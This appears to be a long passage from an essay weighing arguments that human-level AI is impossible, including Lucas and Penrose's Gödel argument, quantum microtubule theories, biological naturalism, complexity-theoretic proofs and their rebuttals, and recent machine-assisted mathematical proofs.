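The second argument avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require scanning a brain. Chalmers reasons that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can too. Evolution has no foresight and tries changes at random, whereas engineers can plan, borrow ideas and discard a bad design at once.

One objection is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom show that we can't dismiss such luck as improbable and infer from the appearance of intelligence on Earth that it isn't very hard to evolve, because that ignores a selection effect. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to ask the question, so every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens.

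Suppose that a billion planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it evolves on half of them, and if it is hard, on one in a million. Before looking at any evidence, we consider these two hypotheses equally likely.

If an astronomer picked one of these planets at random, finding intelligent life there would be 500,000 times as probable if intelligence is easy as if it is hard, so the astronomer should become almost certain that it is easy. We, however, didn't pick the Earth at random. There would be 500 million civilisations if intelligence is easy and 1,000 if it is hard, but every one of them would find intelligence on its own planet. Since we were certain to find intelligence here under either hypothesis, finding it should leave our probability that intelligence is easy at 50%.

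Some philosophers disagree with this last step because they accept the self-indication assumption, the principle that our existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This would restore the full factor of 500,000, and Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to it. But the same principle implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. It leads to this strong conclusion from almost no evidence, which is a good reason not to rest the case for AGI on it.

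### What other animals add

Intelligence outside our own ancestry is better evidence, because the selection effect doesn't guarantee it; we could have existed without clever octopuses or crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

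To continue the example, suppose that clever animals evolve in several separate lineages on 90% of planets like ours if such intelligence is easy to evolve, and on 1% if it is hard. Finding several such lineages on Earth should then raise our confidence that it is easy from 50% to about 99%.

This covers only part of the route to human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and evolving those may have been the step that took luck. No other species has reached the human level, so the last steps could be hard to evolve, though Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. Crow intelligence might also be a dead end, like chess programs that could beat every human player but do nothing else.

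The timing of evolution is some evidence about that last stretch. Suppose our ancestors had to pass n unlikely steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears this early is 0.8ⁿ. That share is 21% with seven steps and about 1% with twenty.

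A long chain of lucky accidents is therefore improbable, although any single step could still have been extremely unlikely. Using the same model, Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one extremely unlikely step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But Brandon Carter, the physicist who devised the model, concluded from the timing that intelligence probably never appears on most planets like ours.

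Whether evolution got lucky matters less to premise 1 than to premise 3, the claim that continued development eventually succeeds. If human intelligence was a one-in-a-trillion accident, engineers might never find it by blind search, but they could still study and copy human brains.

Even without bad luck, blind search would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal brains within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, though their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. That is at least ten trillion times what the fastest computers can do. Engineers could do much better than rerunning evolution, because it mostly selected for other things, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. After reading their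 paper, Chalmers gave the evolution argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

### Why AGI need not copy the brain

Neither argument predicts how people would first build AGI. Chalmers also listed as possible routes direct programming, which he thought unlikely to work, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Aircraft engineers learned from birds, but passenger planes have fixed wings.

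Machine learning has since become the main route, and the developers of GPT-6 Astra built it without a connectome. Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games is better evidence that engineers can find workable designs for intelligence than anything we can infer about evolution on other planets. Brain emulation could therefore stall for centuries without refuting the trajectory argument, just as the failure of flapping aircraft didn't show that people would never fly.

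Emulation still matters as a fallback in case machine learning levels off below AGI. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people could not design a machine more intelligent than themselves without completely understanding their own minds. Chalmers answered that a brute-force copy of the brain could reach the human level without much theory, and that researchers could then experiment on the copy to learn how it works.

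If brain emulation failed, the effect on premise 1 would depend on why. The failure would not count against the premise if engineers gave up because scanning cost too much or because better AI had made the project pointless. It would be a much more serious problem if they measured everything biologists consider relevant, simulated it accurately, and the emulated brain still could not think. The most likely explanation would be that they had missed some ordinary detail, but if they had included every such detail, the brain might be using a process that their computers could not carry out.

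## Whether the brain does something no machine can

A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure could work out its results, given enough time. Some things are not computable. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If human thought relied on something uncomputable, no ordinary computer could fully emulate a brain, however fast it was. This would be the strongest version of the barrier in the brain, and the best-known argument for it comes from mathematical logic.

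### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that is strong enough for simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. F is consistent, so it can't do both. Therefore F does not prove G, and G is true.

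The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetic it can produce corresponds to the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove, so the machine cannot produce G.
3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
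4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, and so is not that machine.

Engineers could give the machine G as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would have its own Gödel sentence. They could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences automatically. Lucas answered that the machine would have to follow some rule to add them, and that Gödel's method applies to the system that includes the rule.

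The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Few logicians accept it, mainly because of step 3.

### Knowing that one is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician can go beyond what the machine can prove only by knowing that F is consistent, which Gödel showed a consistent F cannot prove. People have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument requires them to recognise that whatever system describes their own reasoning is consistent, and that system might be as complicated as a brain.

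In a review titled *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) imagined a program for an ideal mathematician's brain, as long as the New York telephone directory. Each rule of reasoning the mathematician consciously uses might be plainly valid, and the program might generate exactly those rules, yet nobody reading the code could tell that it did. Penrose thought it implausible that people would rely on rules they could not recognise as sound, but this is much less strange if the rules are millions of lines of code that nobody consults.

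Lucas replied to a similar objection that other mathematicians, and computers, could help to construct the sentence. Such help would not show whether the system was consistent. Lucas argued that people reject contradictions when they notice them, so their inconsistencies are mistakes rather than a policy, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But that assumption could be false even if we cannot avoid making it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error.

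Putnam added that a program which imitated real mathematicians would have to be able to take back earlier statements, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. Lucas had claimed that it does, as long as definite rules govern the changes. Putnam's argument is stronger, because the theorem in its usual form requires that some program could list everything the system accepts, and in general no program can list the statements that another program will never take back.

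Penrose's 1994 book also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers considered much better than Lucas's (*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, 1995). Suppose a mathematician assumes that the formal system F describes her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, so she concludes that F is sound. F′, which is F with her assumption added as an axiom, must then also be sound, so she can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But if her assumption is correct, she now reasons exactly as F′ does, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a formal system describes her reasoning.

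Chalmers argues that the problem is her certainty that she is sound, which leads to a contradiction by itself. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would also believe that she believed it, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it, and her beliefs are inconsistent. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a computer, so even a mind that no program could describe could not have the certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

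*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that arithmetic can verify its own consistency if consistency means that its actual derivations are free of contradiction. That might help a machine check its own work. But Gödel's theorem uses a different definition, and the paper accepts that a machine cannot prove its own consistency in that sense, so Putnam's telephone directory remains the better answer to Lucas.

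Gödel was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### What Lucas's machine could still do

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not rule out AGI. The one question a given machine is sure to fail concerns a sentence about its own workings. Lucas himself called this question "niggling", and a different machine could answer it. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all other respects. He also allowed, though he thought it implausible, that a sufficiently complex assembly of valves and relays might acquire a mind and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then have refused to call it "a machine within the meaning of the act",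 but people would still have built it, which is what matters for the trajectory argument.

There is also a mathematical reason why uncomputability alone can't stop a machine from matching human work. Every finite list is computable, because a program can contain the whole list. With 100 different characters, there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible questions of 3,000 characters, or about a page. Some program contains the answer a human expert would give to each of them, but nobody could store that program, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So if human thought is uncomputable, the obstacle for engineers would be that no program of manageable size comes close to matching it.

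Penrose's position is a more serious threat to AGI than Lucas's, because Penrose thinks human understanding in general depends on an uncomputable process. If he is right, ordinary computers might do badly at much intellectual work.

### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose looks for this process in physics. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, which collapses into a single state when someone measures it. Standard theory treats the result as random. Penrose proposes that gravity causes the collapse and that the result follows a law no computer could simulate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place the process in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

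*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the time a superposition takes to collapse as t = ħ/E, where ħ is a tiny constant from quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy of separating the superposed masses. The more tubulin (the protein in microtubules) is in superposition, the larger E is and the sooner the collapse comes. The theory originally had a collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, and each collapse involved about 20 billion tubulin molecules. Since 2014 it has also allowed collapses after a ten-millionth of a second, which need about 10¹⁵ molecules.

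A superposition has to survive until that moment, but contact with surrounding molecules tends to destroy it first, an effect called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant activity of neurons takes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the longest-lived superposition would last only a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of this activity.

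In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński disputed Tegmark's assumptions about the electrical properties of microtubules, among other things. They calculated that coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or up to a tenth of a second if gel inside the cell keeps the surrounding water ordered. The two calculations differ by a factor of at least 100 million, so they can't settle the matter. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), a review, suggests that other evidence against the theory may be stronger than the argument from decoherence. For example, Orch OR favours microtubules with one arrangement of tubulin, but those in mouse brains mostly have another. Its proponents answer that a minority with the favoured arrangement could be enough.

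Experimenters have since found quantum optical effects in microtubules outside the body. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that when tubulin absorbed light, the energy spread about 6.6 nanometres, and that two anaesthetics reduced this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang think a quantum process explains the spread more naturally than a classical one. But 6.6 nanometres is only about a quarter of a microtubule's width, and Orch OR needs a coordinated state across at least billions of molecules.

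Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. These rats took longer to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright than rats not given the drug, and Ma and Wang report similar results in mice. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, counts such findings in favour of Orch OR. They are reasonable evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but weak evidence for quantum computation, because a drug that stabilises microtubules could also affect neurons in ordinary chemical ways.

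According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living brain. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to the theory, was still arguing for direct measurement of quantum coherence in microtubules.

Even if someone measured quantum computation in microtubules, the brain might still be computable. A quantum computer solves some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory. Penrose's barrier also requires quantum collapse to follow an uncomputable law, and no experiment on microtubules has tested that. His main reason for believing in such a law is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so if that argument fails, there is little reason to expect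 one.

### Building the process into a machine

Chalmers argues that even if Penrose is right about both the brain and the physics, engineers could still build AI, because it need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that uses an uncomputable process in nature, and if neurons can use such a process, an artificial device might too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the mind follows symbolic rules, but Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's view still allows for intelligence in networks of simple connected units, roughly the design of today's leading AI systems.

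The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a computer could never create a system more powerful than a computer. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers said that this holds only for a machine limited to its own resources and digital signals. A machine that could handle physical materials might build a device that uses the uncomputable process, just as people could.

This answer holds only if the process can occur outside the brain. The experiments on light absorption give some reason to think it can, since they used microtubules in solution, outside any living cell. Engineers could put protein in their machines if the process required it, but they might have to grow tissue if it worked only in living neurons. The Lemmy commenter, who spoke of non-biological substrates, would then have been right to allow for the exception. Penrose's theory therefore casts more doubt on AGI built from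 conventional chips than on AGI in general.

A permanent barrier would have to be something that affects human behaviour and that no artificial system could have. The main candidate is a non-physical mind that acts on the brain, as some dualists propose. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised the standard objection in 1643, when she asked René Descartes how a soul without physical extension could move a body. This form of dualism also implies that some neurons fire when the physical forces on them would not make them fire, and nobody has observed this.

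Even this form of dualism isn't a barrier by itself, because if minds attach to suitably organised brains, they might also attach to suitably organised machines. In 1950 Turing answered the religious objection that only God can create souls by saying that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp that power than people do when they have children. The dualist must therefore also claim that non-physical minds work only with living bodies. We can't rule this out, but there is no evidence for it. Dualists who believe that consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on behaviour don't provide a barrier, because on their view the physical brain produces all behaviour.

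### Understanding, consciousness and life

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) groups the argument from Gödel's theorem with objections about what outputs a machine can produce from its inputs. Such objections, if correct, would limit what machines can do. The philosopher John Searle's best-known objection differs because it assumes that the machine gives the right outputs.

In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Whichever side is right, the room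 answers the questions, and a machine that performed as well at every kind of intellectual work would be AGI by the performance standard.

Searle's biological naturalism holds that the biology of the brain causes conscious states much as the biology of the stomach causes digestion. He accepted that an artificial system with the same causal powers as the brain could also think, but he argued that simulation doesn't reproduce those powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Most intellectual work, however, produces information, which a simulation can supply. For example, a simulation of someone doing arithmetic gives real answers, and a computer can write a real proof.

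The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a newer version of biological naturalism in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025. He emphasises that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating conditions such as blood pressure and temperature, and he suspects that conscious experience depends on this activity. A neuron also has to use energy to maintain itself and replace its parts, so Seth doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of as cleanly as we separate software from hardware. If he is right, even a very detailed simulation of a brain might not be conscious.

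Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and argues that people wrongly expect them to go together because they do in humans. His view is compatible with AGI. It would become a barrier only if some intellectual work required consciousness, or if intelligence were also linked to living material, as he thinks consciousness is. That link would make brains harder to copy, but engineers could still use other designs. A patient might refuse to confide in a machine therapist that felt nothing, but the patient would then be preferring a person even though the machine had the ability to do the work.

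### What machines proved in 2026

Lucas and Penrose thought the limits of machines were clearest in mathematics, so recent results there bear on their claims. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

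Alpöge contributed a great deal. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and then steered the search towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. Someone who thinks machines lack insight could therefore attribute much of the insight to him, although by his own account Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

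That is harder to do with the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample, found by an internal Claude model, for the standard, separable kind of Hilbert space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the Lean version uses only standard axioms and passes three independent checkers. The written proof is only five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, so it isn't just the product of an exhaustive search too long for anyone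 to follow.

These proofs don't formally refute Lucas or Penrose. Gödel's theorem implies that every consistent system of the relevant kind leaves some true sentence unproved, but it doesn't imply that the unproved sentences include the ones people find hard. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean shows that Lean's axioms were always sufficient to prove it. A machine could prove many more famous conjectures and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also conceded that machines could surpass people at almost everything else, so no list of their successes could contradict him.

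The proofs count against the practical claim that mathematical discovery needs an insight computers lack. If that claim were true, we would expect programs on ordinary chips to handle routine proofs and fail at problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. Neither proof was there to copy, and even if the programs only recombined what people had written, people also prove many theorems by combining known ideas in new ways. People still chose both problems, but Penrose's argument was about seeing that mathematical statements are true, not about choosing questions.

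Lucas pictured a mathematician who sees a truth that a formal system can't reach. The Riemann proof reverses these roles. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true because programs have checked every step in a formal system, but no one can see why it is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

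Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check proofs, so a system can learn from huge numbers of attempts. Most jobs have no such automatic check, so a machine that proves great theorems might still be a poor manager or lawyer, for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

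## Whether human-level cognition is possible but out of engineers' reach

A machine could also fail at such work even if everything the brain does is computable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Many people who doubt that AGI will ever come take a similar view, regarding the brain as an ordinary physical system but believing that nobody will ever build its equal.

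If they are right, premise 3 is false, because development could continue forever without producing AGI. But the trajectory argument sets no deadline, so its critics must show that AGI is too hard to build even with centuries of work. Critics have tried to prove this using the mathematics of complex systems and the theory of computation.

### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a company that sells AI systems to insurers and other businesses, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their second edition keeps the core argument of the first, from 2023:

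1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.

A conversation is a complex system in the technical sense used here. A remark may depend on something the speakers said ten years ago, and each remark changes what they are likely to say next. Throws of a die, by contrast, don't depend on earlier throws, and the average of many past throws is a good guide to future ones. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of a complex system's past behaviour is good enough to train a model that predicts it, and that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. They count turbulence,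 the irregular swirling of a fluid, among the simplest complex systems, yet nobody can calculate its flows exactly.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they claim that people will never have the mathematics to predict from those laws what a brain will do. They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, and argue that getting around the problem would take a more far-reaching discovery than calculus. They don't think engineers can match the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person.

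### Whether AGI needs a model of the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) disputes most of these steps. He objects to step 2 on the grounds that AGI has to do what people do but need not do it in the same way. People also vary widely in ability, so a machine only has to come within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them. But GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without any model of the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only emulation can produce general abilities.

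Step 3 requires more accuracy than intelligence seems to need. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. People cope with a complex world using simplified and partly wrong ideas of it, and Rapaport sees no reason why a machine could not. Engineers design safe aircraft without predicting every eddy over the wing. Similarly, a machine in a conversation has to give a suitable reply, and there are usually many, but it doesn't have to predict what the other speaker will say.

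Rapaport objects to step 4 because Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no one knows how to model complex systems well enough, not that it is impossible. When Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, he derived a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They survey existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come. The complex-systems textbook they rely on most denies that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as "algorithmic".

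Landgrebe and Smith published the first edition in the same week that ChatGPT came out. They wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to reply appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject. The second edition applies the argument to these models too, and they still make mistakes that few people would make. But if small errors always grew as quickly as Landgrebe and Smith claim, long conversations with a language model would regularly turn into nonsense, and most do not.

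### How a search can outgrow any computer

A more precise argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a host is choosing guests from 100 people, subject to conditions that each involve three of them, such as "Ann, Bob or Chloe must come". Each person either comes or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion lists a second could check every list for 20 people in about a thousandth of a second, but for 100 people it would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

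Faster computers hardly help, because doubling the speed lets the host consider just one more person in the same time. Some methods are cleverer than checking every list, but all known ones still take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

Now suppose that each condition involves only two people, such as "Ann or Bob must come" or "Bob and Chloe can't both come". If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, so Chloe can't, and so on. The host follows this chain until it ends or leads to a contradiction. If it leads to a contradiction, the host tries inviting Ann instead, and if that fails too, no list can work. Otherwise, the host keeps the choices that worked, moves on to someone the chain didn't reach, and never has to go back. With 100 people, this takes at most 200 chains. There are as many possible lists as before, but the structure of the conditions lets the host avoid searching through them.

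Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. An intractable problem has no such method, though it may still have many easy cases.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning to behave like a person is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

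Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are humanlike, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. The program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n), where n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method can sometimes fail, but the same limit applies to how fast its chance of success can shrink.

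The task sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method can do it. Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. We receive samples of inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every output correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to work out which. The proof goes as follows:

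1. Suppose there is a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, and repeat the process several times.
4. If any of the programs clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

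Such results depend on unproved assumptions that most computer scientists accept. One is P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast method solves every case of problems like the host's three-person conditions.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but wrong in exponentially many situations. Building cognition piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

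If that is right, the trajectory argument faces a serious problem, because extra time helps little when the work required grows exponentially. Suppose that each extra unit of complexity doubles the work, and that computing power doubles every two years. A century of progress would then let engineers handle only 50 more units. They would need a route that the theorem doesn't cover, such as brain emulation, which uses measurements of the brain as well as examples of behaviour.

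Related work suggests that understanding the brain may be intractable too. *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) recounts an argument by Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij that even with perfect data, scientists could not tractably infer the processes that produce behaviour. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) suggests that similar barriers may explain why neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour. These arguments are a problem for any plan to explain cognition before building it. They apply less to machine learning, because engineers can train a system without being able to explain how it works.

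### Arbitrary data and human data

The main published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), finds the flaw in the second step of the proof. Dr Ingenia's task is supposed to be about human behaviour, but Perfect-vs-Chance allows any data that a fast program could generate. A method might learn human behaviour but fail on those other data, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a short, fast program can do. Computer scientists already knew this, and it doesn't imply that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

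Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By replacing "situations" with photographs and "behaviours" with labels, we could conclude that no machine can tractably learn to label them, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure, since chess players follow the rules of chess and speakers mostly follow grammar. The general problem being intractable doesn't make learning human behaviour intractable, just as three-person conditions being hard doesn't make the host's problem hard when the conditions involve only two people.

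A problem's worst-case difficulty is often a poor guide to how hard it is in practice. No known method for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is fast in every case. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Predicting how proteins fold is intractable in general in standard models, but *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* notes that only the restricted set of proteins that living things use matters in practice.

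Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human cognition is too general for this comparison, because people can deal with an unlimited range of situations. But someone who can discuss any subject still doesn't behave arbitrarily. Guerzhoy considers a better defence, that people can carry out any procedure they choose, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. For example, someone might encrypt messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text from the message alone, but no other person could either, so AGI doesn't require that ability.

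Children are good evidence that human behaviour is learnable, because every child learns to behave like a person from limited experience, with a brain of limited size. This is compatible with the theorem, because a child's brain doesn't need to be able to learn arbitrary data. It has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that learned to label ImageNet had a simpler inductive bias. It looked for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suited photographs.

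A suitable bias for learning human behaviour therefore exists, at least in living brains. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers might never find one for a machine. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't.

In the later *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or the appearance of such beings on Earth was exponentially unlikely. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened. This argument is weaker than the one from children, because the selection effect that weakens Chalmers's evolution argument applies here too.

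### Whether intelligence needs a body and a history

Guerzhoy also finds that many objections to language models are claims about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. Guerzhoy interprets this as doubt that a system can learn such a model from text alone. Supporters of embodiment go further, holding that intelligence develops only in a body that acts in the world and has a history there.

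Landgrebe and Smith illustrate how much such a history contains with *One Boy's Day*, a 1951 book by the psychologist Roger Barker and colleagues. The book takes about 450 pages to record what a seven-year-old boy did, and where, in a small Kansas town on 26 April 1949. Each of his acts, including his mental acts, belonged to a particular setting. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a machine that emulated human mental life would have to deal with a vast and constantly changing set of such settings.

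People do learn a lot from experience that they never write down, such as how hard to grip an egg or when a colleague's silence means disagreement. But engineers can give machines cameras, microphones and robot bodies, and let them learn the same way. Even if a machine needed a childhood as long as a person's, the extra twenty years would not undermine the argument, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Engineers could then copy what the machine had learned into others, so only one machine would need the childhood.

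The body need not be human. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at driving around but can navigate by markings on the floor. Much intellectual work also seems to need less bodily experience than supporters of embodiment would expect, since language models write software and prove theorems without ever having had a body. The need for embodiment therefore probably makes the engineers' task harder, and much harder if many jobs depend on knowledge that only experience can supply. It would be a barrier only if the body had to be alive, and there is no good evidence for that.

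### The brain's energy efficiency

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough to emulate a brain by most estimates, uses about 20 megawatts, a million times as much. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the supercomputer's electricity costs about $48,000 a day, compared with about five cents for the brain's 20 watts.

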